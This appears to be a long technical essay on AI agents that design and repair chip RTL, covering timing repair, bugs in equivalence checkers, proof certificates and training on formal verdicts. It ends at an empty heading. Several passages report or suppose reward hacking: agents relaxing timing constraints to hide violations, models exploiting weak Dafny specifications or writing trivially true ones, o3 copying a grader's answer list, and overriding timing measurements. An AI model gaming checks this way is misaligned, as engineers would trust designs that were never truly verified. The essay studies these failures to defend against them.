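Missing a false path only wastes some of an engineer's time, but a real path declared false goes unchecked. The single accuracy figure doesn't separate these two kinds of error. The workshop slides *Toward Intelligent Static Timing Analysis Agents* also list incorrect constraints invented by language models as a risk, but don't measure how often they occur.

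Suggesting timing exceptions is nevertheless a promising task for a language model if another tool proves each one before the timing analyser uses it. The language model may infer from the documentation that a block works at half speed, and a model checker can then confirm that the registers behave that way. If the system discards everything unproved, a wrong suggestion only wastes time, as with helper lemmas. The clock period and the input and output delays can't be checked this way, because they are requirements and agreements with other blocks, and the block's RTL doesn't contain the information needed to check them.

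### Timing repair by language models

Most of the research is about changing the design to meet fixed constraints. *ViTAD* (Lv, Xia and colleagues, 2025) combines the RTL and the timing report into a graph of the signals involved in each violation. A language model uses the graph to identify a cause. The system then looks up repair advice for that kind of cause, and the model rewrites the code. The researchers tested this on 54 cases, which they made by inserting setup violations, hold violations and faulty clock crossings into open-source designs. They ran each case several times, so the table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

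| Model | Alone | With ViTAD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.38% | 71.05% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.33% | 73.68% |
| Claude 3.5 | 55.26% | 69.73% |

ViTAD improves each model's result by 14 to 17 percentage points. The abstract's figure of 19.30 points compares DeepSeek-R1 with ViTAD to GPT-4o alone. Identifying the cause helped more than the repair advice. GPT-4o reached 65.78% with only the cause and 59.64% with only the advice. In one failure, the model had the violation path but didn't properly repair a signal crossing from a processor's clock to a debugging clock without a synchroniser.

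Lv and colleagues don't describe an equivalence check after the repair, so some of the successful repairs may have changed what the circuit does. Timing analysis can't detect such a change. For example, deleting the saturating adder's overflow logic would improve its timing report.

TicTacBench is a stricter test, because each repaired design must pass functional checks and then meet its clock after layout. It has 30 small designs that initially miss their setup deadlines. The eight agents tested could read the original timing reports and run a limited number of estimates before layout. The best agent, running on GPT-5.4, succeeded on 16 tasks, and all eight failed on the same seven. The agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro removed 55.9% of the average violation, compared with 48.7% for the GPT-5.4 agent, but met the clock on only 40% of the tasks. Such partial progress is still useful to an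 engineer.

Successful repairs often changed the structure of the circuit. In one task, the final step of an 8-bit multiplier added four numbers within one clock period. The GPT-5.4 agent moved the registers so that the design added the numbers in pairs, then added the two results in the next period. It was the only agent to succeed on this task, and the worst unsuccessful attempt missed timing by 1.73 ns. Written instructions based on earlier failures, such as finding the code behind the slowest path before editing, raised the success rates of three agents by 3 to 13 percentage points. The tasks had a single clock and the benchmark didn't test hold repairs, so these results don't cover designs with several clocks or hold violations.

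GateTruth included two timing tasks, and none of its seven models produced an accepted solution to either. This result is less clear than it looks because the equivalence check ran out of time on four candidates, so their timing was never measured. The benchmark's equivalence method also can't handle moved registers, which is the change that worked for the multiplier.

Newer models can do well on larger designs. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents in *CLOSER-Bench* to raise the clock speed of the PicoRV32 processor. An agent running on GPT-5.6 reached 181.7 MHz, while the benchmark's own solution reached 99.0 MHz. The pilot had few runs, but its result makes the TicTacBench scores a poor guide to the strongest agents of late 2026.

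Other systems adjust the gates or the layout instead of the RTL. *Retrieve, Schedule, Reflect* (2026) reports that its agents cut the average worst violation from 218.4 to 13.26 picoseconds (thousandths of a nanosecond). That is close to the human baseline of 12.54, though neither eliminated the violations.

Gu and colleagues compared three levels of freedom for agents that modify finished layouts on FPGAs, chips whose logic and wiring engineers can configure after manufacture. When the agents chose from repair procedures written by engineers, 98.2% of attempts passed the functional check. The rate fell to 71.4% when agents issued individual tool commands, and to 17.9% when they built their own procedures. Among attempts that passed, individual commands gave almost no extra speed, with a median gain of 3.4% compared with 3.2% for the engineers' procedures. In a second experiment, agents using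 the engineers' procedures could make repeated attempts and consult notes on how well each procedure had worked before. They raised the maximum frequency by 20.3% on average.

Timing reports also correct mistaken ideas about hardware. Krishna and colleagues report that their processor-building agent once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would shorten the slowest path, as if Verilog ran like ordinary software. The timing reports showed this was wrong. In their later project, the team changed the clock target after the agent had finished a first version of an AI accelerator, and the agent restructured large parts of the design to meet the new target.

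### Passing by changing the constraints

An agent that can edit the constraints file can remove a violation by changing the constraints, which is easier than fixing the design. The table shows what an analyser would report for the slower adder under different constraints.

| Constraints | Reported setup slack |
|---|---|
| 1.00 ns clock, no exceptions | −0.10 ns |
| 1.20 ns clock | +0.10 ns |
| 1.00 ns clock, two-cycle path | +0.90 ns |
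| 1.00 ns clock, false path | None |
| No clock definition | None |

Only the first row describes the adder that the engineer asked for, but the other four reports contain no violation. An agent could produce one of those four without intending to deceive. It might have learned from public examples that engineers often fix a failing path with an exception, but not when the exception is valid.

This risk is hypothetical so far, since none of the studies discussed here documents an agent that relaxed timing constraints to pass a check. Zhou and colleagues designed their benchmark to audit unconstrained paths, to prevent what they call timing evasion, but they don't report a case of it. GateTruth disqualifies any agent that edits the constraints. TicTacBench couldn't have revealed this behaviour because its agents submit only RTL.

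The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that agents don't do it. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) notes that benchmarks for hardware agents generally can't detect when an agent exploits the test. The closest measured case comes from software for graphics chips, where *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) found that 3.3% of agents' submissions had overridden the functions that measure running time. An engineer can detect the equivalent trick in a hardware design by rerunning the timing analysis with the original constraints file, which would again show the slower adder missing its deadline by 0.10 ns.

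## Deciding how far to trust the checking tools

Rerunning a check with the original constraints still relies on a large program, and large programs have bugs. *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools* (Yu and Ren, 2026) counts about 850,000 lines of C in the public version of ABC, an open-source program for synthesis and equivalence checking. Nobody can review that much code by hand, so an engineer has to decide which parts to trust and which to check another way.

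### What a verdict depends on

For a verdict to hold, five things have to be correct:

- The front end, which reads the source files and works out what each expression means, including how many bits it has and whether it is signed.
- The translation of that meaning into gates and then into clauses for the solver.
- The solver, which decides whether the clauses have a solution.
- The libraries, which define what each ready-made cell computes and how long it takes.
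- The scripts, which choose the files and options and turn the tool's log into "pass" or "fail".

Suppose a bug in the front end makes it treat the carry-in as 0 in every file it reads. The faulty adder gives wrong results only when the carry-in is 1, so the solver finds no difference between it and the reference. The solver's proof is valid, but it applies only to the two circuits with the carry-in fixed at 0.

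This is a soundness bug, because the tool reports a proof of something false. A completeness bug makes the tool fail to prove something true, by reporting a false counterexample or rejecting valid code. A run that exceeds its time limit is neither kind of bug, since some proofs are too hard for any tool.

Soundness bugs, which can make a tool pass incorrect code, are more dangerous than bugs that produce false counterexamples. An engineer can replay a false counterexample in a simulator and see that the outputs agree, but nobody investigates a pass. Loose assertions are dangerous for the same reason.

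### Wrong verdicts from commercial equivalence checkers

Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues, in *Who checks the checkers?*, looked for both kinds of bug in three major commercial tools that compare C-style models with RTL. Companies trust these tools enough to approve designs based on their results, and the researchers quote a promise of "100% confidence" from a Synopsys blog post. Their fuzzer, Equifuzz, tests the tools with large numbers of small, random programs in SystemC, a C++ library for describing hardware.

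Fuzzing an equivalence checker requires knowing the right answer for each test, and deciding whether two random designs are equivalent would take another equivalence checker. Equifuzz avoids this by generating programs that have no inputs and therefore always compute the same number. It compiles and runs each program to find the number, then uses the checker to try to prove the program equivalent to a Verilog module that outputs that number. Any result except "equivalent" probably indicates a bug.

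On its own, this method finds only completeness bugs, because every pair is equivalent. But a false counterexample contains the wrong number the checker computed. When the researchers put that number into the Verilog and reran the check, the tool usually passed the pair, which exposed a soundness bug. In one case, a program stored −1 as a 10-bit number with two fraction bits and converted it to an 8-bit unsigned integer. SystemC's rules drop the fraction and give 255, but one checker reinterpreted the raw bits and accepted 252.

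Equifuzz found 16 bugs, nine of them soundness bugs, and every tool had both soundness bugs and other bugs. Six of the nine soundness bugs involved valid programs. In the other three, the tool passed a program that it should have rejected. Two vendors confirmed all 12 bugs found in their tools, including seven soundness bugs, while the third had confirmed none by the time of publication.

Each of the bugs needed a combination of two or three language features, which hand-written test suites can easily miss. The paper's examples all concern what a piece of SystemC means or how to compare its result with the RTL, and none is a fault in a solver.

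The rate of wrong answers also depended heavily on the code. In 24 hours of tests on one checker, Equifuzz's 30-step programs produced 789 false mismatches in 8,654 runs, or about 9%. Programs from Csmith, a fuzzer for ordinary C compilers, produced 13 in 2,008 runs, or 0.6%. A tool can therefore be quite reliable on one style of code and much less so on another. Many of these mismatches repeat the same few bugs, so they don't measure how many bugs the checker has.

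### Bugs in synthesis tools, layout tools and simulators

Fuzzing of synthesis tools has a longer history. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools*, Herklotz and Wickerson (2020) describe Verismith, which writes random Verilog, synthesizes it and checks the netlist against the original. After 18,000 hours of processor time on five tools, they reported 11 bugs. Seven produced wrong netlists (four in Yosys and three in the commercial tool Vivado), three caused crashes, and one was in a simulator they used to check counterexamples. One of the Vivado bugs widened a one-bit constant to binary 11 instead of 01. They found no bugs in Intel's Quartus Prime.

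Developers have fixed many of those bugs, but newer fuzzers keep finding others. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs*, reported 15 bugs in Yosys, Vivado and Quartus within five months, nine of which developers confirmed as new. Saravanan, Patnala and colleagues (2025), in *SynFuzz*, simulated RTL and netlists side by side and found seven new synthesis bugs in three processors and an encryption core, along with ten existing translation bugs in Yosys. They also point out that cell libraries have no trusted reference, although every netlist check relies on them.

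Such counts mix bugs of very different severity. Most of the Yosys and Vivado bugs listed in *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2025) are crashes, which delay work but produce no netlist that could mislead anyone. A wrong netlist is more serious, but the equivalence check after synthesis is meant to catch it.

Layout tools can change the logic too, after engineers have finished most of their checks. Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson (2026), in *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines*, ran 57,316 random netlists through Vivado's layout stage, and about 3.3% (nearly 1,900) came out with different behaviour. They traced these failures to two bugs, one of which AMD has confirmed and fixed. An equivalence check on the netlist after layout would catch changes like these, but it wouldn't reveal a wire in the wrong place, because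 it compares only the logic.

Simulators matter because engineers use them to replay counterexamples, and many benchmarks use them to decide whether a design is correct. Zheng, Qu and Lyu (2026), in *GI-RTL-Fuzz*, had a language model write the test designs. Their program counts how often each grammatical pattern has appeared so far and gives a pattern $e$ with count $C(e)$ the weight

$$W(e) = \frac{1}{1 + C(e)}.$$

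A pattern that has never appeared gets a weight of 1, and one that has appeared nine times gets 0.1. The model is prompted to use patterns with high weights, which pushes it towards rarely used parts of the language. The program then runs each design on Icarus Verilog, Verilator and ModelSim and compares the signals tick by tick. This revealed 15 previously unreported bugs and inconsistencies. In one, Verilator accepted an operator between two values, although the language standard allows it only before a single value. The other two simulators rejected the code.

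Solt and Razavi (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, showed that people can also exploit translation bugs in design tools deliberately.

### Whether these bugs cause real failures

Donaldson, who worked on both Equifuzz and the layout study, has written a personal account of his move from formal methods to fuzzing (Donaldson, 2026). In it he says there is a strong case for treating formal tools as critical software, but he is "not fully sold" on the dangers their bugs really pose.

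He had argued the sceptical side at a seminar in June 2025. The seminar's report, *Testing Program Analyzers and Verifiers*, by Christakis, Donaldson and colleagues, lists the conditions for a verifier bug to cause serious harm: it hides a bug in the user's code, no test or review catches the hidden bug, and the hidden bug then causes a serious failure in use. The sceptics thought this combination unlikely, and mistakes in specifications, libraries and compilers more likely. Their opponents replied that one fault in a verifier can affect many users at once, and that verifiers matter more as developers replace tests with proofs.

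The seminar was about software, but its argument also applies to hardware and is fairly convincing for RTL that people write. Commercial checkers have processed human-written designs for decades, so engineers have probably run into most of the checker bugs that ordinary code triggers. Engineers also simulate their designs, which gives them another chance to notice a mistake.

A generator changes several of these conditions. It may combine language features in ways that engineers rarely do, and the Equifuzz bugs all needed such combinations. A company that generates thousands of designs can't review each one closely, so it relies more on the proof. The conditions also stop being independent when the generator keeps trying until a design passes. Each new attempt after a correct rejection gives a rare soundness bug another chance to let a faulty design through.

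A completeness bug can also mislead a generator that learns from counterexamples. Suppose the trusted SystemC model and the generated RTL both correctly output 255, but the checker that computed 252 instead of 255 reports a mismatch. A repair loop gives the counterexample to the language model, which changes the RTL to output 252, and the next check passes. The loop would automatically make the same change that Pardalos and colleagues made on purpose to expose a soundness bug.

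An engineer can prevent this by running the compiled SystemC model on each counterexample before passing it to the generator. The model would output 255, which shows that the checker is wrong. Pardalos and colleagues note that users usually blame their own code for an unexpected result, and a language model in a repair loop may well attribute it to the code too.

None of the studies discussed here documents a generated design that passed because of a bug in a checker. GI-RTL-Fuzz shows that a language model can write code that triggers tool bugs, but its prompts asked for unusual code. The risk is therefore plausible but unmeasured, so precautions that take little effort are a sensible place to start.

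### Certificates from solvers and model checkers

One precaution is to have the tool produce a certificate, a record that a smaller program can use to check the tool's answer. If a solver finds a solution, the solution is its own certificate, because anyone can put its values into the clauses and check that each one is true. If the solver reports that there is no solution, it has to record the steps of its proof.

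The standard format for this is DRAT, which lists the clauses that the solver added and deleted during the search. Take a formula with four clauses:

$$(x \lor y),\quad (x \lor \lnot y),\quad (\lnot x \lor y),\quad (\lnot x \lor \lnot y).$$

The first line of the proof adds the clause $x$. The checker tests this line by assuming that $x$ is false. The first clause then forces $y$ to be true and the second forces it to be false, so $x$ must be true. With $x$ true, the third and fourth clauses also contradict each other, which shows that the formula has no solution. DRAT also allows some clauses that don't follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding them can't make a solvable formula unsolvable.

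The checker has to search for the clauses that produce each contradiction, which can take a long time for a large proof. A related format, LRAT, lists those clauses in the proof. In the example, the line for $x$ would name the first two clauses. An LRAT checker therefore does very little work, and researchers have used proof assistants to prove some of these checkers correct.

A DRAT or LRAT proof begins with the list of clauses. If the front end dropped the carry-in from both adders, the clauses describe the wrong circuits, but the proof is still valid. The same problem arises if the tool makes a mistake when simplifying the miter before it writes the clauses.

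Certificates for model checking start one step earlier, from a description of the circuit. For a proved property, the certificate is the inductive invariant, such as "the counter is at most 4" for the earlier three-bit counter. A separate program checks the invariant's three conditions. Each check is a small SAT problem whose answer can have its own DRAT proof. For a property that fails, the certificate is the failing run, which a simulator can replay. Here too, a valid invariant does not establish that the property holds for the original Verilog if the front end translated it into the wrong circuit.

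The same idea works for timing analysis. A timing analyser could output an arrival time $\mathit{AT}(v)$ for every pin, and a short program could then check that

$$\mathit{AT}(v) \ge \mathit{AT}(u) + d(u,v)$$

for every edge of the timing graph. If the starting times are right and this holds everywhere, no signal arrives later than the listed times, however the analyser computed them. The check still relies on the delays $d(u,v)$, so it can't detect a wrong entry in the cell library.

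### Verified checkers and second tools

Another approach is to prove the checking program itself correct. Pardalos and colleagues mention two tools that show this is possible for other design software: Vericert, which translates C into hardware, and Lutsig, which synthesizes Verilog. They knew of only one such attempt for equivalence checkers, and it handled very simple circuits without registers.

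The main obstacle has been the amount of work involved. Donaldson's example is CompCert, a verified C compiler with about 6,000 lines of compiler code and 32,000 lines of correctness proof. He expects language models to make such projects much easier, and says the best models of late 2025 are much better at writing formal proofs than earlier ones.

As with the circuits proved in Lean, the statement proved can still be wrong. For a hardware checker, that statement includes a formal definition of what Verilog code means. If that definition widens a one-bit constant incorrectly, the proof will show only that the checker follows the incorrect rule.

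A second, independent tool can catch such mistakes, and engineers partly have one already because they check both the RTL and the netlist. In the earlier example, the front end drops the carry-in from every file, and the faulty adder passes the RTL check. If the synthesis tool has a different front end, it produces a netlist that uses the carry-in. The netlist check compares this netlist with the misread RTL and fails, which alerts the engineer. If the synthesis tool has the same front end, the netlist ignores the carry-in as well, so both checks pass and the chip computes 1 + 1 with a carry-in of 1 as 2 instead of 3.

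Herklotz and Wickerson ran into this problem when they tested Yosys, because their equivalence check also used Yosys to read the designs, so some of its bugs could cancel out. They suggest comparing the Yosys netlist with one from another synthesis tool. Tools from different vendors may not read a design independently, though, since vendors may license the same front end.

The netlist check doesn't help if the tool misreads only the reference. In the SystemC example, the repaired RTL and the netlist both output 252, so the check finds no difference. To catch this mistake, the engineer needs a second reading of the reference, for example from running the compiled SystemC model.

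| Remedy | Misread source file | Wrong translation into logic | Solver bug | Wrong library or script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAT or LRAT proof | No | No | Yes | No |
| Model-checking certificate | No | Only errors after the circuit description | Yes | No |
| Verified checker | Only relative to its formal definition of the language | Yes, if the correctness proof includes this step | Yes, if the correctness proof includes this step | No |
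| Second independent tool | Often | Often | Usually | Only if the second tool has its own |

None of these remedies guarantees that the tool has interpreted the source file correctly. Using a second tool is the best way to catch a misinterpretation, but both tools may make the same mistake, particularly where the language standard is unclear. Their results can also differ for harmless reasons, such as how they treat unknown values, so an engineer has to investigate each difference.

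It also takes little effort to test the complete process on designs with known faults. If the script reports a pass for the adder with the carry fault, something in the process is broken. This test exercises all five parts at once, including the script, which no certificate covers. It can find only mistakes that affect the detection of the chosen faults, so it's worth including several kinds of fault. It's also worth repeating the test after every tool update.

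### Solvers and checkers that language models have rewritten

Language models now also rewrite the checking tools. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, in which Claude models edited complete SAT solvers over 70 rounds. The models started with five solvers from a 2024 competition and received feedback only from that year's problems. On the 2025 competition's problems, their three best solvers solved 347, 345 and 344, while that year's winner solved 334 on the same machines. A faster solver leaves fewer checks inconclusive, so chip companies have good reason to want such solvers.

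The models also produced faulty solvers. Eleven versions crashed on some problems, nine were much slower, and four failed the checks on their answers or proofs. SATLUTION detected these failures automatically and discarded the versions. The four that failed the checks are the most worrying, because a user who looked only at the verdict might have believed a wrong answer.

*Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes similar checks for a system called AutoModSAT. A small separate program tests every reported solution, and the proof checker drat-trim tests every DRAT proof. One failure is enough to reject a modified solver. The researchers also compared all the solvers' answers and found no disagreements.

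Passing these tests shows that a solver was right on the test problems. It may still be wrong on the next one, so a company that uses a rewritten solver should keep checking the proof from every run. The company then doesn't have to trust the solver, whoever wrote it, because if the solver gives a wrong answer, the proof check fails and the engineer loses some time.

*IC3-Evolve* (2026) applies the same principle to a model checker. A language model proposes small changes to predefined parts of an IC3 program. The system accepts a change only if every "safe" verdict comes with a certificate that a separate program can check and every "unsafe" verdict comes with a run that can be replayed. The finished checker contains no language model and can still produce certificates.

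Yu and Ren worked on a much larger program, a customised version of ABC with 1.2 million lines. Three coding agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 each edited a separate part of the code. After each change, the system compiled ABC and used ABC's own equivalence engine to check the circuits the new version produced. The system rejected the change if the check found any difference. People stepped in only after more than ten failed attempts in a row.

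This check is less independent than a DRAT proof, because the equivalence engine is part of the program the agents were editing. One agent worked in the directory src/base/abci. In the public version of ABC, that directory also contains the code that builds miters for equivalence checks, so a bad edit there could affect both the optimiser and the checker. Running the check with an untouched copy of ABC, or with a different tool, would remove this risk.

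A synthesis tool that has passed such tests can still produce a wrong netlist for a new design, but the usual netlist check can catch the error. A rewritten front end would need more caution, because every later certificate can be valid even if the front end misreads a file.

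## Deciding what the generator may see, edit and learn from

An engineer can use a checker as a final gate, as feedback in a repair loop, or as a reward in training. As a final gate, the checker runs after the generator has finished, and only the engineer sees the verdict. In a repair loop, the generator receives the verdict, usually with a counterexample, and tries again. In training, each verdict becomes a score, and a training program adjusts the model to write more designs like those that scored well.

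A weakness in the checker does more harm in a repair loop than at a final gate, and more still in training. Suppose a script wrongly reports a pass whenever a run takes longer than an hour. At a final gate, this matters only if a design is both faulty and slow to check. In a repair loop, the generator keeps changing the design until something passes, so a faulty version that is slow to check can end the search. In training, the model is rewarded for such designs, so it writes more of them on later tasks, even if it has no information about the script.

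### Working until the visible tests pass

*Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*, a June 2026 paper from NVIDIA researchers, describes HORIZON, a system that runs a long repair loop without human help. An agent running on GPT-5.3 edits a design, runs the benchmark's own tests, reads the logs and tries again. After the first iteration, 47.8% of the tasks passed across VerilogEval, RTLLM, ChipBench and nine CVDP categories. This is not an ordinary first-attempt score, because the agent may have left work for later iterations. All of the tasks eventually passed, counting a ChipBench task whose specification conflicts with its tests. The slowest category, completing partly written RTL, started at 3.2% and took 82 iterations.

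In another category, the agent wrote test inputs from a test plan. All of these tasks passed too, but the tests exercised only 97.9% of each design on average. The agent stopped work on a design as soon as the benchmark accepted its tests, and the benchmark didn't require full coverage.

The paper warns that the agent may fit a design to the visible tests instead of the specification. The agent could read simulator messages and failure traces, and the same tests guided its repairs and decided its final score. The paper reports no case of this, but the benchmarks had no hidden tests that could have revealed one.

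### Why a proof is harder to overfit

A generator can pass any fixed list of tests by treating each one as a special case. Ten visible tests of the saturating adder need at most ten exceptions. This doesn't work against a sound equivalence check with a trusted reference, because a design passes only if it gives the reference's output for every allowed input. A faulty design therefore fails however many attempts the generator makes. Patching the adder's carry fault one counterexample at a time would take 65,535 rounds.

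This protection covers only what the check compares. A wrong reference, a false assumption about the inputs, a limit on the number of clock cycles, loose assertions or a soundness bug can each let a faulty design through. These are few enough for an engineer to review, unlike all the inputs that tests leave out.

### Repair loops driven by counterexamples

*VERI-SURE* (Liu, Zhou and Jiang, 2026) describes a loop that uses formal tools but does not rely on them for the final decision. An agent turns the request into a design contract, which states the inputs and outputs, the reset, the delay of each output and any assumptions the agent made. Other agents write the RTL and a testbench from this contract. When a simulation fails, a program finds the first wrong output and traces it to the few blocks of code that could have caused it. The debugging agent may edit only those blocks. The system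 undoes an edit unless the first failure moves to a later time, or stays at the same time with fewer mismatches overall.

Two more agents give the debugging agent hints. One writes assertions, which the simulator checks. The other writes a small model of the memoryless logic and compares it with the design using SymbiYosys, an open-source formal tool. Language models wrote both this model and the contract behind it, so a proof against the model could confirm a misreading. The benchmark's testbench therefore decides whether the design passes. This seems right, because a weaker check written independently can expose a misreading that a proof against the generator's own contract would miss. But where a reference testbench exists, the first agent also consults it for interface and timing details. An engineer who copies this arrangement should use a separate testbench for the final check.

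In *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (Tran, 2026), agents running on GPT-4o write properties and use counterexamples to repair the design. The pipeline accepts a repair only if SymbiYosys proves every property by induction. Tran planted one bug in each of six small designs and allowed ten rounds per run. The pipeline repaired an arithmetic unit in all five runs by changing an "and" to an "or", but it never succeeded on the other five designs. GPT-4o is an old model, so the success rate is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, but some of the failures were unrelated to the model's ability to write RTL.

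On a counter, for example, the repair was correct and the tool proved every assertion. The pipeline also required the tool to find a run in which the count reaches 255, which takes more ticks than the tool explored. The pipeline treated this inconclusive result as a vacuous proof and kept sending the properties back for rewriting until it ran out of rounds. On an arbiter, the specification required requesters to take turns, which needs memory, but the module had no registers. No repair could satisfy properties that followed this specification, so a loop allowed to rewrite its properties could finish only by weakening them.

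Tran also found a false pass. The assertions were in a separate module attached to the design with a "bind" command, and Yosys's built-in SystemVerilog reader discarded that module, with only a notice that it was unused. With nothing left to prove, the tool reported a pass. The same faulty design failed once Tran put the assertions in the design's own file. The false pass would have ended a repair loop in the first round. A script can guard against this by comparing the number of proved assertions with the expected number.

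### Training on formal verdicts

Training can use verdicts to select examples or to reward a model's own designs. *VeriThoughts* (Yubeaton, Nakkab and colleagues, 2025) uses them to select examples. Gemini wrote a question for each of about 20,000 existing Verilog designs, DeepSeek-R1 answered it with a new design, and Yosys compared the two. The results label the examples, and other models learn by imitating selected ones. The same kind of comparison scores a benchmark of 291 questions, but no model receives a reward for passing.

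A reviewer found no errors in 50 examples that had passed the comparison. In 42 of 50 that had failed, the question misdescribed the original design, and in 33 of those 42 the new design correctly did what the question asked. Training that used the comparison results as rewards would have penalized those 33 correct answers.

The comparison also covers only the first 50 clock ticks, starting with every register at 0, so designs that differ only later are labeled "equivalent". A few wrong labels among 20,000 examples probably matter little. But if the same check were used as a reward, it would score these faulty designs as highly as correct ones throughout training.

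Shi and Gao (2025), in *EARL*, do use equivalence as a reward. A design gets some credit for compiling and having the right inputs and outputs, and the top reward if the Yosys tool EQY finds it equivalent to a reference. The model writes six designs for each request, and the training program compares each design's reward $R_i$ with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

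A positive $A_i$ makes similar designs more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. If two of the six designs pass, each passing design gets $A_i = 1.41$. If only one passes, it gets 2.24. Rare passes therefore have the largest effect on the model. This is useful when the rare pass is a correct solution to a hard task, but if it is a false pass, the model learns most strongly from the checker's mistake.

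The trained model solved 68.9% of the RTLLM tasks within five attempts, compared with 54.2% for the best earlier model trained by reinforcement learning. But GPT-4 wrote the reference designs and their testbenches, and the filter consisted of those testbenches and another language model. If a design and its testbench contained the same misreading of a request, that error could become the standard, and the trained model would get its top reward for repeating it.

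Other projects base the reward on tests. Liu and colleagues describe the reward in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* as equivalence checking with a testbench. With the 100,000 random tests described earlier, the adder with the carry fault would earn that reward about 47% of the time. *ChipSeek* (2025) adds rewards for low power, delay and area once a design passes its tests. Each of these rewards is the reference design's value divided by the new design's, so halving the area earns a reward of 2. An adder without overflow logic is smaller than a correct one, so if the tests never cause an overflow, the faulty adder gets the higher reward and training favours it.

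Partial credit can also favour the wrong mistakes. Zou and colleagues use a formal checker to weight the assertions their model learns from. An assertion equivalent to the reference gets a weight of 1.0, one that is too loose gets 0.6, and one that is too strict gets 0.4. The last two weights are in the wrong order for an engineer who will rely on the assertions, because loose assertions are more dangerous than strict ones. The researchers call the weights heuristic and didn't test them separately.

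The clearest evidence of what happens when the specification is weak comes from software. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a small model learned to write Dafny programs. It received a reward of 1 for a verified program, 0.1 for one that only compiled, and nothing if it edited the specification or switched off the proof. Over an estimated 200,000 calls to the verifier, the average reward on new tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.539.

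The researchers then inspected the model's answers to five tasks. One specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model's program returned 0. Another included a helper function that computed the answer, and the program called it. Both proofs were valid. The researchers removed tasks with weak or revealing specifications and trained again, and the final reward was only 0.097. The remaining tasks were also harder, so the difference doesn't measure how much of the first score came from shortcuts.

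Letting the model write the specification makes this even easier. In *Re:Form* (2025), researchers rewarded a model for writing specifications that Dafny could prove about a given program, and the model learned to write weak, trivially true ones. For the adder, an example would be "the output is at most 65,535". The researchers added a reward that compares each specification with a trusted one by logical implication, so weak specifications no longer score as well.

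### Five hundred attempts at a check

Suppose a check wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 faulty designs, and a loop submits 500 faulty designs. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\right)^{500} \approx 39\%.$$

If a checker wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 incorrect attempts, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 1% after 10 such attempts and about 10% after 100. Long loops are realistic, since Xiong and colleagues gave their Lean-based agent 100 turns per problem. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is also hard to rule out. Zou and colleagues found that JasperGold confirmed all 144 assertions that their open checker had accepted as equivalent, but even a checker that is wrong 1 time in 50 would pass such a test about 5% of the time.

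The true chance of a false pass can be lower or higher than 39%, because real attempts aren't independent. A checker normally gives the same verdict on the same design, so 500 copies of one faulty design are no more likely to pass than a single copy. Models do repeat themselves, as in the Dafny experiment, where the logged answers converged on short, nearly identical programs. Feedback raises the chance, because each rejection steers the generator away from faults that the checker detects, so the faults that remain are more likely to be ones it misses. If the generator finds a reliable way around the check, a false pass is almost certain.

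The difficulty of the task matters too. Suppose a share $q$ of the attempts are correct, the check accepts all of these and a share $p$ of the faulty ones, and the loop runs until something passes. With independent attempts, the chance that the accepted design is faulty is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,p}{q + (1-q)\,p}.$$

The table shows the results for $p$ = 1 in 1,000.

| Share of attempts that are correct | Chance that the accepted design is faulty |
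|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

A check that is good enough for an easy block can therefore be nearly useless for a block the generator almost never gets right, so a pass after hundreds of failures deserves a closer look than a pass on the first attempt.

### Who owns each file

Restricting what an agent can read and edit has reduced cheating in tasks outside hardware. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models multi-step jobs such as processing data and searching logs. In one run, OpenAI's o3 looked in a folder that the task hadn't mentioned, found the grader's list of answers and copied it. Thaman then locked the evaluation files, limited which files the models could read, verified each step and randomised intermediate results. The share of runs with such exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success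 hardly changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%). Used on its own, protecting the evaluation cut exploits by 41.5%, and limiting file access cut them by 36.9%.

The result suggests that locking files has little downside, though these were mostly 2025 models and the detection rules may have missed some exploits. Locking files matters most for hard tasks, because all 13 models exploited the evaluation more often on harder versions of the same tasks, including two Claude models that never did so on the standard versions.

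For generated hardware, an engineer could divide the files by whether the generator may see them, edit them or learn from them. A waiver is a decision to accept a design despite a reported problem or a missing proof.

| Item | Owner | What the generator may do |
|---|---|---|
| RTL of the block | Design engineer | Read and edit |
| Reference | Verification engineer | Read it if the task requires it |
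| Assertions | Verification engineer | Read the visible ones and propose others |
| Helper lemmas | Generator | Write freely, since the checker proves each one |
| Input assumptions | Engineer responsible for the neighbouring block | Read and propose |
| Clock constraints and timing exceptions | Timing engineer | Read, and propose exceptions |
| Waivers | The engineer who signs them | Read |
| Scripts and tool settings | Team that maintains the tools | Run |
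| Withheld checks | Verification engineer | Nothing |

Whether the generator should see the reference depends on the job. It must see an old circuit to rewrite it, but may then repeat the circuit's mistakes. In training, the model can also learn to copy a visible reference, as happened with the helper function in the Dafny experiment.

Locking a file protects it better than telling the generator not to edit it. Tran's repair agent receives the design and the assertions in one file and has to leave the assertions unchanged. A safer script would delete the assertions from the returned file and insert a protected copy before each check. For the final check, the engineer can use a machine that the generator can't write to, take only the RTL from the generator, and search it for assumptions and tool instructions. Copying every other file from its owner's version also undoes any change to the timing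 constraints.

Locked files can still be wrong, so the generator should be able to report a suspected mistake in an assertion or the reference, along with a counterexample, and let the file's owner decide whether to change it. If the owner changes the file, every check that used the old version has to run again.

### Checks that the generator never sees

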